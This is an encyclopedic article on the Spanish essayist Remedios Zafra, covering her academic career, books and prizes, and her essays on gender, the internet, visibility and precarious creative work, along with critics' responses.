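# Remedios Zafra: career, essays and views on technology and creative work

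## Training, university posts and prizes

Remedios Zafra (born in Zuheros, Córdoba, in 1973) is a Spanish essayist and a research professor at the Institute of Philosophy of the CSIC (Consejo Superior de Investigaciones Científicas), Spain's national research council. Zafra writes about how digital technology changes the way people see themselves, and about cultural and academic workers who increasingly receive visibility and hope in place of money. The books combine philosophy, social criticism and literature. *El entusiasmo* (2017), on passion and low pay in creative work, had reached a fifth edition by 2023. *El informe* (2024), on the paperwork that takes time away from intellectual work, won Spain's national essay prize in 2025.

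Most of the public facts about this career come from Zafra's own CV. The University of the Basque Country (EHU) holds a printout of it, made from Zafra's website in March 2025. Shorter biographies from museums and publishers largely overlap with the CV. Spain's official gazette, the *Boletín Oficial del Estado* (BOE), independently confirms the latest promotion and the 2025 prize, two of the more important items.

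### Training

The CV lists a degree and a doctorate in art, a second degree in social and cultural anthropology, doctoral studies in political philosophy and an international master's in creativity, all without dates or universities. According to ELMCIP's *Remedios Zafra*, an entry in a database of electronic literature, the doctorate is from the Universidad de Sevilla and the thesis dealt with art, the internet and collectivity. (The Spanish wording, "una tesis sobre Arte, Internet y Colectividad", reads more like a subject than a title.) Zafra seems not to have completed a second thesis in political philosophy, since the CV lists only one doctorate.

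The art degree was probably from Sevilla too. The second page of the CV, in the copy at EHU (2025), lists Zafra as a student delegate there from 1993 to 1996, with a seat on the university's governing board and in its assembly. In 1995 she also helped run its cultural service. She later won a state prize for a book about bureaucracy.

Zafra (2020) explained in an essay for the journal *Revista de Occidente* how she went from an art degree to writing about the internet. Painting, as she had encountered it, meant repeating procedures with little creativity or conflict. She began to ask what distinguished some conceptual artworks from some visual poems, since they looked identical except for being labelled visual art or literature. That question led her to digital works, whose similarities intrigued her just as much but proved superficial. The net.art that interested her (art made for the internet,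 and often about it) explored what the internet would bring, rather than depending on software effects or treating the network as another place to hang pictures. In her essays, she still uses art to work out what a technology will do to people.

### Teaching and projects, 2000–2020

From 2002 to 2020 Zafra was *profesora titular* at the Universidad de Sevilla, a permanent post one step below *catedrática* (full professor). Zafra's courses covered art, innovation and research, creative writing, gender studies and digital culture. Zafra also tutored social anthropology at UNED, Spain's national distance university, and was an associate lecturer at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. The ELMCIP entry lists a course on the "politics of the gaze" for a master's degree at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Some of this work overlapped with the Sevilla job, since CCCB's *Remedios Zafra* (2017),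 a biography from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, lists the Sevilla and UNED posts together.

In 2019 Zafra gained accreditation as *catedrática* in arts and humanities. In Spain this means an evaluation agency has certified that a candidate's record is strong enough to compete for a chair, which a university must then open. Zafra's CV lists no chair at Sevilla, and Zafra left the university within a year or so.

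Zafra had a permanent university job when *El entusiasmo* came out in 2017, so the book's account of precarity (work and life without stable income, contract or prospects) does not describe her own contract that year. But her CV also shows two decades of project work around cultural institutions. She handled communications for the journal *Acción Paralela* and for w3art, an online service for artists. She advised the education ministry's centre for educational technology between 2002 and 2005, and then a working group on art, science and technology at the state science foundation, FECYT, which produced a green paper and a white paper on the subject. The CV does not show how much of this work was paid, or how well.

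Nearly all of this work concerns gender and the internet. According to her CV, Zafra's lecture at the Museo Reina Sofía in Madrid in March 2001 was among the first in Spain on cyberfeminism, the feminist thought and art about women, computers and the internet that began in the 1990s. From 2009 to 2015 she directed X0y1, a platform for research and art about identity and network culture, which she created with the Centro Andaluz de Arte Contemporáneo in Sevilla. For the first three of those years she also led a project under the national research plan on gender and cyberspace in art and visual representation. Another project, *Her techno hobby. Her techno job*, was about gender and engineering and ran in 2011 and 2012 with the DeustoTech institute in Bilbao. A laboratory on gender and technology at the Fundación Telefónica in Madrid followed in 2016.

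Zafra's visiting posts abroad were mostly in London and mostly at art schools: the Slade in 2003, Central Saint Martins in 2010 and the Royal College of Art in 2011. In 2016 Zafra was at London South Bank University's Centre for the Study of the Networked Image and at Princeton. CCCB also lists stays in Guadalajara, Mexico, and at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia. The list includes no computing departments. This fits Zafra's books, which approach technology through images and the people who look at them.

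### The CSIC

Zafra was first a visiting researcher at the CSIC's Institute of Philosophy (IFS-CSIC) in 2006. In 2019 the CSIC journal *Isegoría* published her Aranguren lectures, an essay on "connected intimacy". She moved to the institute permanently in or around 2020, when her Sevilla post ended. It is a fairly natural home for someone trained in art and anthropology. The institute says it was founded in 1986 and covers subjects ranging from ethics and the philosophy of language to feminist theory and studies of science, technology and society.

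Spain's public research bodies have three civil-service ranks for researchers. *Científico titular* is the entry grade, *investigador científico* the middle one and *profesor de investigación*, or research professor, the top. A table in the state's 2025 job offer, published in the official gazette on 16 July 2025 (BOE, 2025), lists 225 posts at the first rank, 40 at the second and 13 at the third.

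Zafra reached the top rank, research professor, by internal promotion. The CV predates the promotion and describes Zafra only as a researcher at the institute, without a rank or date of entry, but the official gazette (BOE) documents the process. The science ministry opened the call in March 2023. The BOE's *Resolución de 22 de mayo de 2025* (2025), published on 29 May, lists Zafra among the successful candidates in humanities. Successful candidates had twenty working days to submit their documents, though those who were already civil servants could provide a certificate instead of proving the same things again. Formal appointments from the same call followed in the BOE's *Resolución de 1 de diciembre de 2025* (2025), more than two and a half years after the call opened. *El informe*, which presents the idea of "bureaucratic sadness" (the loss of spirit that comes from spending working time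 on forms and justifications), appeared in May 2024, a little over a year after the call opened.

At the institute, Zafra directs a research group called Gender and Technological Culture from Art and Representation. In 2025 she was also directing its International Seminar for Young Researchers, according to *Remedios Zafra* (2025), a biography from Cristianisme i Justícia, a Jesuit study centre in Barcelona. She previously served on the board of trustees of the Royal Academy of Spain in Rome and on the CSIC's Women and Science Commission, according to the biography and *Anti-intellectual rise and anti-feminist rise*, a lecture announcement from the Museo Reina Sofía.

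Zafra gave that lecture in March 2026 to open the programme of the museum's José Luis Brea Chair. The chair honours the critic who founded *Acción Paralela*, the journal whose communications Zafra had once run. Zafra also works steadily for a wider public, and the CV lists contributions to the newspapers *El País* and *La Vanguardia* and to the morning programme of Spain's national radio. Gómez Payo (2026) reported in *Remedios Zafra abre el Aula de Cultura de SUR en Málaga* that Zafra opened the new season of a newspaper's public lectures in Málaga in September 2026.

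### Books

The list below follows the CV and adds *Historia de una mujer sin nombre* from ELMCIP. The years are those of the printed editions. The two earliest books, *Las cartas rotas* and *Habitar en (punto)net*, date from 2000 and 2001, years before the editions listed here.

| Year | Title | Publisher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | *Habitar en (punto)net. Estudios sobre mujer, educación e Internet* | Universidad de Córdoba |
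| 2004 | *e-dentidades* (online work) | Mediateca CaixaForum |
| 2005 | *Las cartas rotas. Espacios de igualdad y feminización en la Red* | Instituto de Estudios Almerienses |
| 2005 | *Netianas. N(h)acer mujer en Internet* | Lengua de Trapo |
| 2007 | *Lo mejor (no) es que te vayas* (literary work) | Ministry of Agriculture |
| 2010 | *Un cuarto propio conectado. (Ciber)espacio y (auto)gestión del yo* | Fórcola |
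| 2010 | *X0y1. Ensayos sobre género y ciberespacio* (as editor) | Briseño |
| 2012 | *#Despacio* (fiction) | Caballo de Troya |
| 2012 | *Historia de una mujer sin nombre* | Briseño |
| 2013 | *(h)adas. Mujeres que crean, programan, prosumen, teclean* | Páginas de Espuma |
| 2015 | *Ojos y capital* | Consonni |
| 2016 | *Los que miran* | Fórcola |
| 2017 | *El entusiasmo. Precariedad y trabajo creativo en la era digital* | Anagrama |
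| 2021 | *Frágiles. Cartas sobre la ansiedad y la esperanza en la nueva cultura* | Anagrama |
| 2022 | *El bucle invisible* | Nobel |
| 2024 | *El informe. Trabajo intelectual y tristeza burocrática* | Anagrama |

The right-hand column shows that Zafra published with universities, public bodies and small literary presses until around 2017. Three of her four books since then have come out with Anagrama, one of the best-known Spanish-language literary publishers. Her subject moved at about the same time, from women and the internet to creative and intellectual work in general, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to her larger readership. *Un cuarto propio conectado* is the only book the CV lists in translation, with Italian and English editions in 2012.

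### Prizes

Many of Zafra's books won prizes, several before publication. This is common in Spain, where publishers, savings banks and town councils run essay competitions for unpublished manuscripts, and the award often includes publication.

| Year | Prize | For |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Carmen de Burgos essay prize | *Las cartas rotas* |
| 2001 | Research prize of the Leonor de Guzmán Chair | *Habitar en (punto)net* |
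| 2004 | Caja Madrid essay prize | *Netianas* |
| 2006 | Spanish government's literary prize for women in rural and fishing areas | *Lo mejor (no) es que te vayas* |
| 2010 | Communication prize of the Catalan association of women journalists | Not tied to a book |
| 2013 | Málaga essay prize | *(h)adas* |
| 2013 | El Público prize for literature | Work as an essayist |
| 2014 | Meridiana culture prize | Career |
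| 2017 | Anagrama essay prize | *El entusiasmo* |
| 2017 | Estado Crítico prize | *El entusiasmo* |
| 2022 | Jovellanos international essay prize | *El bucle invisible* |
| 2025 | National Essay Prize | *El informe* |
| 2025 | Maruja Mallo Prize for Thought | Not tied to a book |

Caja Madrid was a savings bank, and the Instituto Andaluz de la Mujer, which gives the Meridiana, is the Andalusian government's women's institute. The Anagrama and Jovellanos prizes come from publishers, Anagrama in Barcelona and Ediciones Nobel in Oviedo. *El bucle invisible* won the Jovellanos, which is why it is her only recent book not published by Anagrama. The Museo Reina Sofía biography lists the Maruja Mallo prize, named after a Galician surrealist painter, without its awarding body. Her smaller honours include a third prize for poetry in 2005, an award from the magazine *Yo Dona* in 2023 and a best-writer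 award from *Cuadernos del Sur*, the literary supplement of the newspaper *Diario Córdoba*.

Biographies disagree about what the 2013 El Público prize was for. The Museo Reina Sofía press note *Remedios Zafra give A Lecture in the Museo* (2026) links it to *Ojos y capital*, which was not published until 2015. The museum's lecture page links it to *(h)adas*, while CCCB describes it as a prize for Zafra's work as an essayist.

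Three of Zafra's prizes have been called "national", but only the 2025 prize, for *El informe*, is awarded by the state. Her CV calls the 2000 award the "Premio Nacional de Ensayo Carmen de Burgos", and ELMCIP uses "national" for both that prize and the Caja Madrid one. In the names of such competitions, *nacional* usually means only that writers from all over Spain may enter. The 2025 prize is the Premio Nacional de Literatura in the essay category, which the Ministry of Culture awards once a year by an order that the minister signs. When a short biography of Zafra mentions a "National Essay Prize", the year shows whether it is the state prize.

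The BOE's *Orden CLT/1325/2025, de 24 de octubre* (2025) gives the jury's reasons. The jury calls the book a reflection on late modernity, a homage to freedom and creative passion, and a strong critique of the conditions of intellectual work today, citing bureaucratic violence, administrative sadness and technological dehumanisation. It credits Zafra with proposing a "radical revolt" in which people take back their time and their culture and so recover the pleasure of thinking. It also praises the "poetic prose" and endorses the book's diagnosis that present ways of organising production lead workers into a self-discipline that slowly kills creative activity and makes jobs in the sector more precarious.

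This verdict comes from the jury of a literature prize. The citation uses much of the book's own vocabulary and includes no data on working hours, pay or health. It is good evidence that *El informe* impressed its readers as writing and as protest, but the jury did not need to settle whether paperwork really affects intellectual workers in the way the book describes.

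## Early books on women, identity and the internet

Between 2000 and 2016 Zafra argued that the internet lets women try out ways of being that home and work had closed to them, but that it also brings the old roles back and turns presenting oneself to others into a kind of work. Both views were present early. Faciabén (2012), in a review of *Un cuarto propio conectado*, quotes a line from *e-dentidades* (2004) in which Zafra says that producing a new world online is as feasible as helping to keep the old one going. Zafra therefore did not begin as a believer and become a sceptic, although the emphasis changes from book to book, as does where Zafra looks for hope.

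The hope came from cyberfeminism. In the early 1990s the Australian artists' group VNS Matrix wrote ironic manifestos in the style of cyberpunk science fiction. The British theorist Sadie Plant argued that networks were fundamentally feminine because they had no centre or hierarchy, and that technology would make gender roles superfluous without any political campaign. Plant drew on Donna Haraway's cyborg, a part-human, part-machine figure that Haraway proposed as a way out of fixed identities. When cyberfeminists met in 1997 at Documenta, the art exhibition in Kassel, they preferred not to define the movement. In *Arte, Feminismo y Tecnología*, Zafra (2014) reports that Plant later admitted the liberation she had predicted was largely for privileged women. Zafra also agrees with the artist Faith Wilding that cyberfeminism had to go beyond philosophy and poetry to be politically useful. In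 2019 Zafra and Teresa López-Pellisa published an anthology of the movement, which the review *Ciberfeminismo* (2021) describes as covering thirty years of its history.

### *Netianas*: becoming a woman online

The subtitle of *Netianas* (2005), *N(h)acer mujer en Internet*, combines *nacer* (to be born) and *hacer* (to make), playing on Simone de Beauvoir's line that one is not born a woman but becomes one. In a review of the book, Trujano Cruz and Bucio Solís (2018) explain that a *netiana* is a "political fiction", an online subject who works in or on networks to create relationships beyond gender, class and race. She might be an artist, a critic, an activist or a user. Zafra offers the figure for women to take up, much as Haraway offered the cyborg.

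The argument depends on the body being hidden online. In a chat or a blog, people read a woman's words without first judging her face. In *Detrás de máscaras y avatares*, a study of masks across Zafra's work, Touton (2023) quotes the book's remark that "the interface is a way of eliminating the face". In an interview about the book, Zafra compared this with make-up. Women have long been obliged to cover one face to produce another, so they have an advantage online, where everyone has to do this.

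Zafra had some reason to value anonymity. According to Touton, publishers for years turned down the manuscripts she sent under her own name, and she was published by small presses and through prizes whose juries did not know whose work they were reading.

But Zafra also argues in *Netianas* that stereotypes persist online, because people carry the gender norms they learned offline into their exchanges there. Trujano Cruz and Bucio Solís, writing thirteen years after the book, point to young women who post photographs in search of recognition for a slim, "well-formed" body. This is a serious problem for a theory built on the absence of the face. They also object that the netiana project gets little response outside feminist and like-minded circles. Limited reach doesn't make the theory false, but it matters more than it would for an ordinary thesis, because the netiana is meant to change how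 women behave online and can't do so unless they adopt it.

### The connected room

In an endnote to *Un cuarto propio conectado* (2010), Zafra explains that *Netianas* started from myth and artifice, whereas this book starts from a real self in a particular place. The place is a room with a soft chair, a laptop, a modem and a drink, which stands on a separate surface because Zafra has lost keyboard keys to spilled drinks before.

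Zafra's *Un cuarto propio conectado* takes as its model Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own* (1929), which argued that a woman needs a private room and five hundred pounds a year to write. The article version of Zafra's work (2011) treats Woolf's demand as one about how houses distribute people. The layout of a home gives some people certain occupations and, with them, certain expectations of life. Women had the care of the family, which brought no pay or prestige. A woman who takes a room for study breaks that arrangement, and she can think about public matters there even though the room is private. Zafra then adds a networked screen to the room and examines the consequences.

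The door stops marking the boundary between private and public. A woman can publish, work and meet people from a room that nobody else enters, without going through the usual channels for producing and distributing creative work. Zafra borrows a comparison with the garages where Silicon Valley's founders tinkered, but notes that a room of one's own carries no such male tradition. (The book also admits to some resentment at not having played with the boys in the garage, and at not knowing more about code.)

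Her body stays out of sight, at least at first, and others see what she chooses to show. But even an invented body follows conventions, as Zafra found when she entered Second Life, a virtual world where users move about as avatars. She kept the default body to watch unnoticed. In Touton's retelling, this drew attention to her instead, because other users could tell at once that she was a beginner.

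An internet connection changes what it means to stay at home, though not equally for everyone. Zafra calls the connected room emancipating when someone who has been able to leave it chooses to return. Working from home has a different history for the many women who had only recently left the home for paid work.

Then there is the work itself. Paid employment, housework, looking after one's profiles and contacts, and teaching oneself to use the tools all end up in the same room. Zafra's word for much of this is prosumption. A prosumer both produces and consumes online content, usually without pay. (Zafra's footnote takes its definition from Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors are a fair example.) The comparison with housework has several parts:

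- Both take time to produce something, but people file both under consumption.
- Both support somebody else's income. Housework frees other members of the household for paid jobs, while profiles and comments give Facebook, YouTube or the Spanish network Tuenti their value.
- Neither brings a wage. Tradition held that housework had its reward in "payment with love", and social networks likewise run on affection and contact.

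Zafra adds the example of IKEA, whose customers buy an image of a furnished room and then do part of the manufacturing themselves. People come to the connected room to save time, but they need more and more time to produce what they consume.

The analogy works well for value but less well for necessity, because a child needs feeding every day, while an adult can close an account. Zafra would probably reply that the networks have become part of people's relationships, so people also lose something by closing an account. She also suggests that perhaps most of these prosumers are women, but gives no figures.

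The screen also lets others look in. In the opening pages of *Un cuarto propio conectado*, Zafra (2010) calls it a window, a mirror, a blackboard and a panopticon (a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching). Faciabén picks out the example of Google's search box. People type into it as if into a confessional, believing their words are private, but Google stores the words and uses them to choose advertisements.

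In the 2011 article, Zafra concedes that the cyberfeminists made a basic mistake. Although bodies do not travel through the network, pictures of them do, and people increasingly demand these as proof that the other person is real. The pictures bring the stereotypes back. A woman also cannot simply decide to be someone else, because her social identity depends partly on how other people recognise her. This argument is the strongest part of the case against the cyberfeminists' hope, because it would hold even if no company made money from the network.

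Zafra keeps a narrower version of the hopeful case. People can alter a picture of a body because it is not the body itself, and the internet puts the means of altering and spreading pictures into every connected room. No earlier medium did that for women, and feminists have no golden age of inclusion to be nostalgic for. Zafra answers those who say cyberfeminism failed by arguing that effective feminist work is patient and daily. But the change has to be collective, and it has to reach the industries that make the images. It also takes time to oneself, free of demands for comments and ratings. Zafra asks for this time in the closing pages, but no longer mentions the income that Woolf wanted along with a room.

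### *(h)adas*: copying and creating

Lack of money is also a theme in Zafra's fiction. *#Despacio* (2012) is set on a station platform where trains no longer stop. People live there, and the announcements come after the trains have passed. Zafra told Corroto, in *No debemos idealizar las redes sin identificar sus posibles mecanismos de opresión*, that the late announcements were like the notices of dismissals and pay cuts that reached Spanish workers after the decisions had taken effect.

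One passage, which Touton quotes at length, makes a better argument about economic dependence than much of the theory around it. It takes up another of Woolf's ideas, the "angel in the house", the self-sacrificing housewife whom Woolf said she had to kill in order to write. In Zafra's version, a mother kills her angel more than once. But she has no car, no driving experience and no certificates that would get her a paid job, so she has to go on living with the corpse, which is practically the same as living with the angel.

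In *(h)adas* (2013), Zafra looks back at the history of women and machines. *Hadas* is Spanish for "fairies", and without the *h* the title contains Ada, for Ada Byron, better known as Ada Lovelace. The publisher's description on BookBeat introduces the book through the verbs "program", "prosume" and "type". Besides Byron, the book features two obscure women, Adela and A. D., whose domestic technologies range from the sewing machine to the personal computer.

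Zafra's central distinction is between typing that copies and typing that creates. In her reworking of the chapter on typing, she lists secretaries, call-centre operators and assembly-plant workers, women who have always worked at the machines but repeated what someone else had decided. Ada Byron shows how copying can become creation. Her notes on Luigi Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed, went well beyond correcting equations. Humanidades Digitales' *Internet feminista (?)*, drawing on Zafra, describes how punched cards would make up a program by setting the type of operation, the constants and the variables.

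Skill did not guarantee women credit or the freedom to work. The book also tells the story of the Scottish scientist Mary Somerville, whose first husband disliked women studying. Touton quotes Zafra's description of those years as a "life of pretence", which ended when Somerville was widowed at twenty-six. Zafra had told Corroto the year before that women online still spend more of their time on unpaid work for other people, a feminised prosumption (producing and consuming at once) that resembled housework.

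Following the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, Zafra also describes a male angel, the "angel of heaven", who seems to think and invent without a body, a home or anyone looking after him. To make him visible, she suggests imagining that women had founded Google, Facebook, YouTube, Apple and Microsoft. Everyone would notice that the founders were all women, and somebody would have described their hair and clothes, but people treat the fact that the real founders were men as unremarkable.

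In *(h)adas*, Zafra expects little from the network on its own. In *Netianas* a woman could gain something just by going online without showing her face, but now Zafra thinks women have to get into the places where people design what appears on the screen. She wants them "infiltrating" technology companies, schools, games and the image industries, because political art that stays inside the art world works like a bubble and leaves daily life as it was.

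### *Ojos y capital*: being seen as value

In *Ojos y capital* (2015), the darkest of these essays, Zafra proposes that eyes and capital are becoming near-equal currencies. The first chapter opens with a child covering a doll's eyes. The child may want to spare the doll an upsetting sight, or to hide it from a machine that is looking, as people cover their faces when someone surprises them with a camera. Zafra keeps both explanations because a person online is always both watching and being watched.

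In the preface to the second edition, Zafra writes about her own failing sight. She uses a tiny telescope to read street names and train times, and things she cannot bring into focus barely exist for her. She thinks something similar has happened to everybody online, where many people equate existing with being seen.

The interview with Corroto gives the clearest account of how being seen online becomes a measure of worth. There is too much online for anyone to look through, so users themselves want filters. The filters promote what many people have already seen, so more people see it, and in time "most seen" passes for "most valued". Those who control the filters gain power without having to forbid anything. Zafra calls worth measured this way scopic value, a term she was still using in a 2026 lecture at the Museo Reina Sofía. In *#Despacio*, a character called Mr Nuts keeps a stand of the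 least-sold items in protest.

Zafra hypothesizes that the system gains control over visibility, which people now take as a guarantee of existence and value, and also gains the material for dominating people, which they hand over more or less knowingly. She draws on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who found an obligation to give, receive and give back in many cultures. Online, this obligation looks like free choice, and companies present their property as public space. Users then have mostly their shared presence in common, rather than any political or moral tie.

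Zafra's use of the word "prophylactic" shows how her view of the internet became more critical. In 2010, as Touton notes, she used it for the safety of the connected room, where a woman could act without physical danger. In 2015 she called the screen a prophylactic for the gaze, because it spares the viewer the discomfort of looking someone in the eye and some of the responsibility for what happens to them.

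In *La censura del exceso*, Zafra says that returning to an earlier state is not the aim, even if the change is irreversible. Her treatment of views and money as nearly equal currencies is a metaphor with an obvious gap, since views cannot be used to pay rent. Zafra says in the preface that some threads of the book lead to *El entusiasmo*, where payment in visibility becomes the main subject.

Zafra wrote the short novel *Los que miran* (2016) at the same time as *Ojos y capital*. After her brother's death, the narrator films her small nephew, hiding her face behind the camera to protect him from seeing her grief. She also announces that she will stop keeping up appearances, whatever the consequences. Touton reads this as a turning point, after which Zafra writes more directly about her own life. Touton also thinks that Zafra has dropped any utopian illusion about the internet in these later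 texts. A 2019 letter supports this reading, since Zafra writes in it that the internet now reinforces a self that people endlessly present, expose and sell.

### Experience as evidence

Faciabén, Touton, and Trujano Cruz and Bucio Solís do not press the obvious criticism of these books, that angels, fairies and netianas are not data. Faciabén comes closest, remarking that *Un cuarto propio conectado* does not aim to be a definitive study of the online subject, but means this as a description and praises the book's conceptual coherence. Touton defends the method on the grounds that archives hold so little about ordinary women's lives that women writers have to imagine part of their own history, and that Zafra's characters work rather like experiments that readers can try on themselves.

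Zafra tells readers of *Un cuarto propio conectado* not to expect a treatise in any discipline. She offers her own experience and reading as "one more argument of authority", and openly presents her partiality as a guarantee of authenticity. This is reasonable where she redescribes something familiar, as when she compares running a profile to housework, because readers can check the comparison against their own lives. In the same way, Matesanz and Ríos-Coello (2021) were able to use the connected room as a name for a new kind of private space in *La construcción sensible del espacio privado en la modernidad líquida*.

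Relying on a description of one person's room is less reasonable for claims about how many people do something, or how much. Finding out whether women do most of the unpaid work on social networks, or whether time online reduces the capacity for sustained attention, requires surveys and time-use diaries.

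## Passion, low pay and anxiety in creative work

*El entusiasmo* (2017), which won the Anagrama essay prize, is about people who have degrees and a vocation but cannot make a living from the work they trained for. Zafra had already written about unpaid online work in *(h)adas*. In *El entusiasmo*, she argues that employers can pay artists, writers, researchers and lecturers very little because they love the work, or have learned to look as if they do. *Frágiles* (2021) answers readers who recognised themselves in *El entusiasmo* and asked where that left them.

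### From vocation to unpaid work

Anagrama, its publisher, describes *The Enthusiasm* (2017) as a book for people born at the end of the twentieth century, who grew up with plenty of hope until a crisis brought instability that turned out to be permanent.

In the first chapter, Zafra (2017) begins with the old picture of the artist who gives up comfort for art. That artist was usually a man, and often already lived in some comfort. Poor people rarely had the education or free time even to want such a life. Public education now allows the poor to study and create, but people still expect real artists to make sacrifices and consider it in poor taste for them to talk about money.

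A graduate who wants to write or do research finds mostly temporary jobs and takes what she can get. This suits employers, who spend little, and for a while it suits her too, because she can treat each job as a step towards something better while she puts off her own projects. Employers then use her enthusiasm as a reason to offer her experience, visibility or affection instead of a wage. Zafra borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "symbolic capital" for such rewards, which include prestige, followers or a line on a CV but don't pay for food.

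In a review of the book, Badía Fumaz (2018) highlights Zafra's attack on conferences, exhibitions and journals that charge participants. Participants pay to work because they need the entries on their CVs to compete for jobs.

Zafra distinguishes between intimate enthusiasm, the excitement of creative or intellectual work itself, and induced enthusiasm, which the market encourages and workers may fake. She does not object to the first, as Corral Cañas (2018) stresses in another review. The second comes from the way employers choose workers. One of the book's epigraphs is the question of how anyone could pick the sad person when the enthusiast is there. If the keenest applicant gets the job, even exhausted people have a reason to act keen. In *Mujeres precarizadas* (2025), García Vicente and Pérez Valera quote Zafra's explanation that this is useful to employers because a mask of motivation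 hides conflict and keeps production going at a lower cost.

In *The precariousness of the privileged*, an article for the magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis* that draws on the book, Zafra considers why people in creative work don't just say no. Refusing upsets the person who asked, and the worker may lose a contact who could have helped later. It also makes the worker less visible in a field where people get work by being known. Social networks make this worse because they show everyone's activity around the clock and attach numbers to it. A follower count that stops growing looks like failure. Colleagues who might have refused together instead watch each other as competitors.

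Much of the resulting overwork happens without anyone directly ordering it. In the article, a woman dreams about her holidays because only then can she catch up and do the work that really motivates her. Zafra calls this self-exploitation, although she later doubted the word.

### Sibila

Zafra tells much of *El entusiasmo* through a woman named Sibila, Spanish for "sibyl", a prophetess of the ancient world. In *Nadie sabe lo que puede un texto*, a study that covers the book, Asencio Navarro (2021) describes Sibila moving from city to city for work, always into a room with the same few things: a bed, a table and perhaps an armchair. She works there alone, on tasks that have less and less to do with her vocation, and the people who assign them never call her a worker.

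Many of the offers come from people as badly off as Sibila. In return for accepting, she gets the satisfaction of having helped, which, in Zafra's phrase, stings but does not feed. This complicates the book's case against employers, because if the person asking for a free article has no budget either, the lack of money starts higher up and refusing that person will not fix it.

Towards the end, Sibila puts on too much lipstick, drinks too much coffee and tells her bosses in public what she thinks of them. She hopes to burn out her enthusiasm and cause a short circuit in the system. According to a passage quoted in a review in the journal *URU* (2019), the change is only internal, and nothing relevant happens outside.

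Zafra calls her approach "intimacy versus statistics". She says that describing reality is not enough to understand it, because any description is a lens that keeps only part of a scene. She wants several lenses, and uses the character Sibila as one. Asencio Navarro adds a political reason for the character: a shared name can turn scattered private troubles into a common one. "The proletariat" did this by making work a matter for everyone rather than just for a boss and a worker. Earlier writers had described "the precarious worker", but without the vocation and the link to women's unpaid work that Zafra gives Sibila.

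Critics disagree about how much of Sibila is Zafra. The article *Cultura digital, autoficción, género y precariedad en «El entusiasmo» de Remedios Zafra* (2024) treats Sibila as Zafra's autofictional double, while Asencio Navarro thinks biography dissolves in the character. Zafra says she observed dozens of colleagues, students and friends, as well as herself, which gives both readings some support. But readers cannot tell which hardships in this composite occur together in one real life and which Zafra combined. Reviewers vouch for the portrait mainly by recognising themselves in it. Corral Cañas describes the "blush and astonishment" of discovering that the book is about her, and lists the interns, temporary lecturers and unpaid contributors in it. This testimony is real, but it comes from the people most likely to review such a book.

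### Gender and class

Zafra gives Sibila a woman's name because she thinks Sibila's conditions are typical of work that women have traditionally done, even when a man is doing it. She returns to the comparison with housework, calling payment in love a "terrifying myth", and finds the same reasoning behind the idea that creative work is its own reward. Friends and relatives reason this way when they ask an artist for a free portrait or poem.

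Zafra also says there is a surplus of women among humanities and social science graduates, many of them unemployed or in precarious work, and that they are the ones who suffer when public authorities cut back on care for dependent people. She says cultural jobs are full of women until the jobs bring prestige, better pay and explicit power, and then "things change". If Sibila became pregnant, Zafra says, many people would think it natural for her to drift away from work. Researchers could test most of these claims using official employment and pay data.

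Class determines which artists can afford to turn down bad offers. In the *Barcelona Metròpolis* article, a rich man tells Sibila that he has money but she has conflict, which is what one needs to create. She thinks her conflict is useless while she is afraid of being poor. Zafra points out that turning down offers, which people admire in artists, takes much less courage with savings or a family to fall back on. She adds that upbringing encourages this boldness particularly in men, by teaching them to put vocation before family duties. Moreno (2022), who comes from a lower-class background, develops the point in *La fragilidad como resistencia colectiva*, a review of *Frágiles* written as a letter. She compares people like herself to factory workers dressed up as bourgeois women, proud of their success but hardly able to get through the next day.

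Zafra has responded to the objection that someone with an education and a home is privileged and has little to complain about. She acknowledges that others are worse off, and says that their lives and dignity are at stake, while Sibila risks losing her dreams. But she told the magazine *La Marea* that calling people "privileged" keeps them quiet, because nobody rebels over something they think is a luxury. She added that intellectual workers can amplify the voices of people the public does not hear, but stop doing so when their own jobs absorb them.

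The first half of this reply is convincing, since somebody is always worse off, so the objection would rule out almost any complaint about work. The second half needs more support, because writers with secure incomes might use their free time to speak up for the poor or might write about something else.

### *Frágiles*: letters to the readers

*Frágiles* began with a complaint from a journalist, who told Zafra that *El entusiasmo* described a working life so like her own that she now found that life harder to bear. The journalist said Zafra had made her uncomfortable without offering a concrete alternative. According to the publisher's page on the book, Anagrama's *Fragile*, she kept asking, "Where is the hope?" Moreno heard much the same from friends, who said they already knew all this because they lived it every day, although Moreno herself did not find *El entusiasmo* hopeless.

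Badía Fumaz concludes that the solution in *El entusiasmo* is to reject induced enthusiasm and protect the intimate kind, even if this means earning a living from something else. One person can do that, but it does little to raise pay in the field, because another applicant will take the low-paid job.

Zafra planned her answer as a single letter, but by then her inbox was full of long messages from other readers, and the book became a series of letters to an unnamed "friend". She addresses this friend with the formal *usted* because, she told *La Marea*, people are most truthful with strangers. Sibila is no longer the protagonist, and Zafra tells the story in her own voice. Sibila's name remains in the title of a working diary of exchanges with readers, which Zafra quotes at the start of chapters.

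One early title was *La ansiedad de los leves*, roughly "the anxiety of the slight". Zafra had in mind the small tasks that fill a working day, which reminded her of the repetitive factory labour that the philosopher Simone Weil described. In *Frágiles*, anxiety, normally a passing response to a threat, has become a permanent state with no single cause that the worker could remove. Its sources include fear and the prominence the culture gives to things people are supposed to want. In *Malestares en la cultura contemporánea* (2024), Tocino Rivas connects this with Zafra's term *vidas-trabajo*, or "work-lives", in which people find it hard to say where work stops. Zafra applies Weil's idea that rebellion turns into submission beyond a certain intensity to people who answer email in bed.

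This account of how a certain kind of work feels is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of how common anxiety is, because Zafra relies on her own life and on letters from readers who already identified with Sibila. Tocino Rivas also discusses *Malestamos* (2022) by Javier Padilla and Marta Carmona, who work in health care and distinguish serious psychological problems from a general mood of tiredness, worry and low expectations. Most of what Zafra calls anxiety seems closer to the general mood, although she also writes about work making people physically ill.

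Zafra has doubts about the term "self-exploitation", which comes from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han. She told *La Marea* that it is useful for looking at the worker but can put the whole responsibility on the worker. She compares this with the way patriarchy made women responsible for enforcing their own subordination. In a passage that Asencio Navarro quotes, the good worker, whether a man or a woman, feels guilty about resting, as the good mother once did, and stays a little later or does one more favour.

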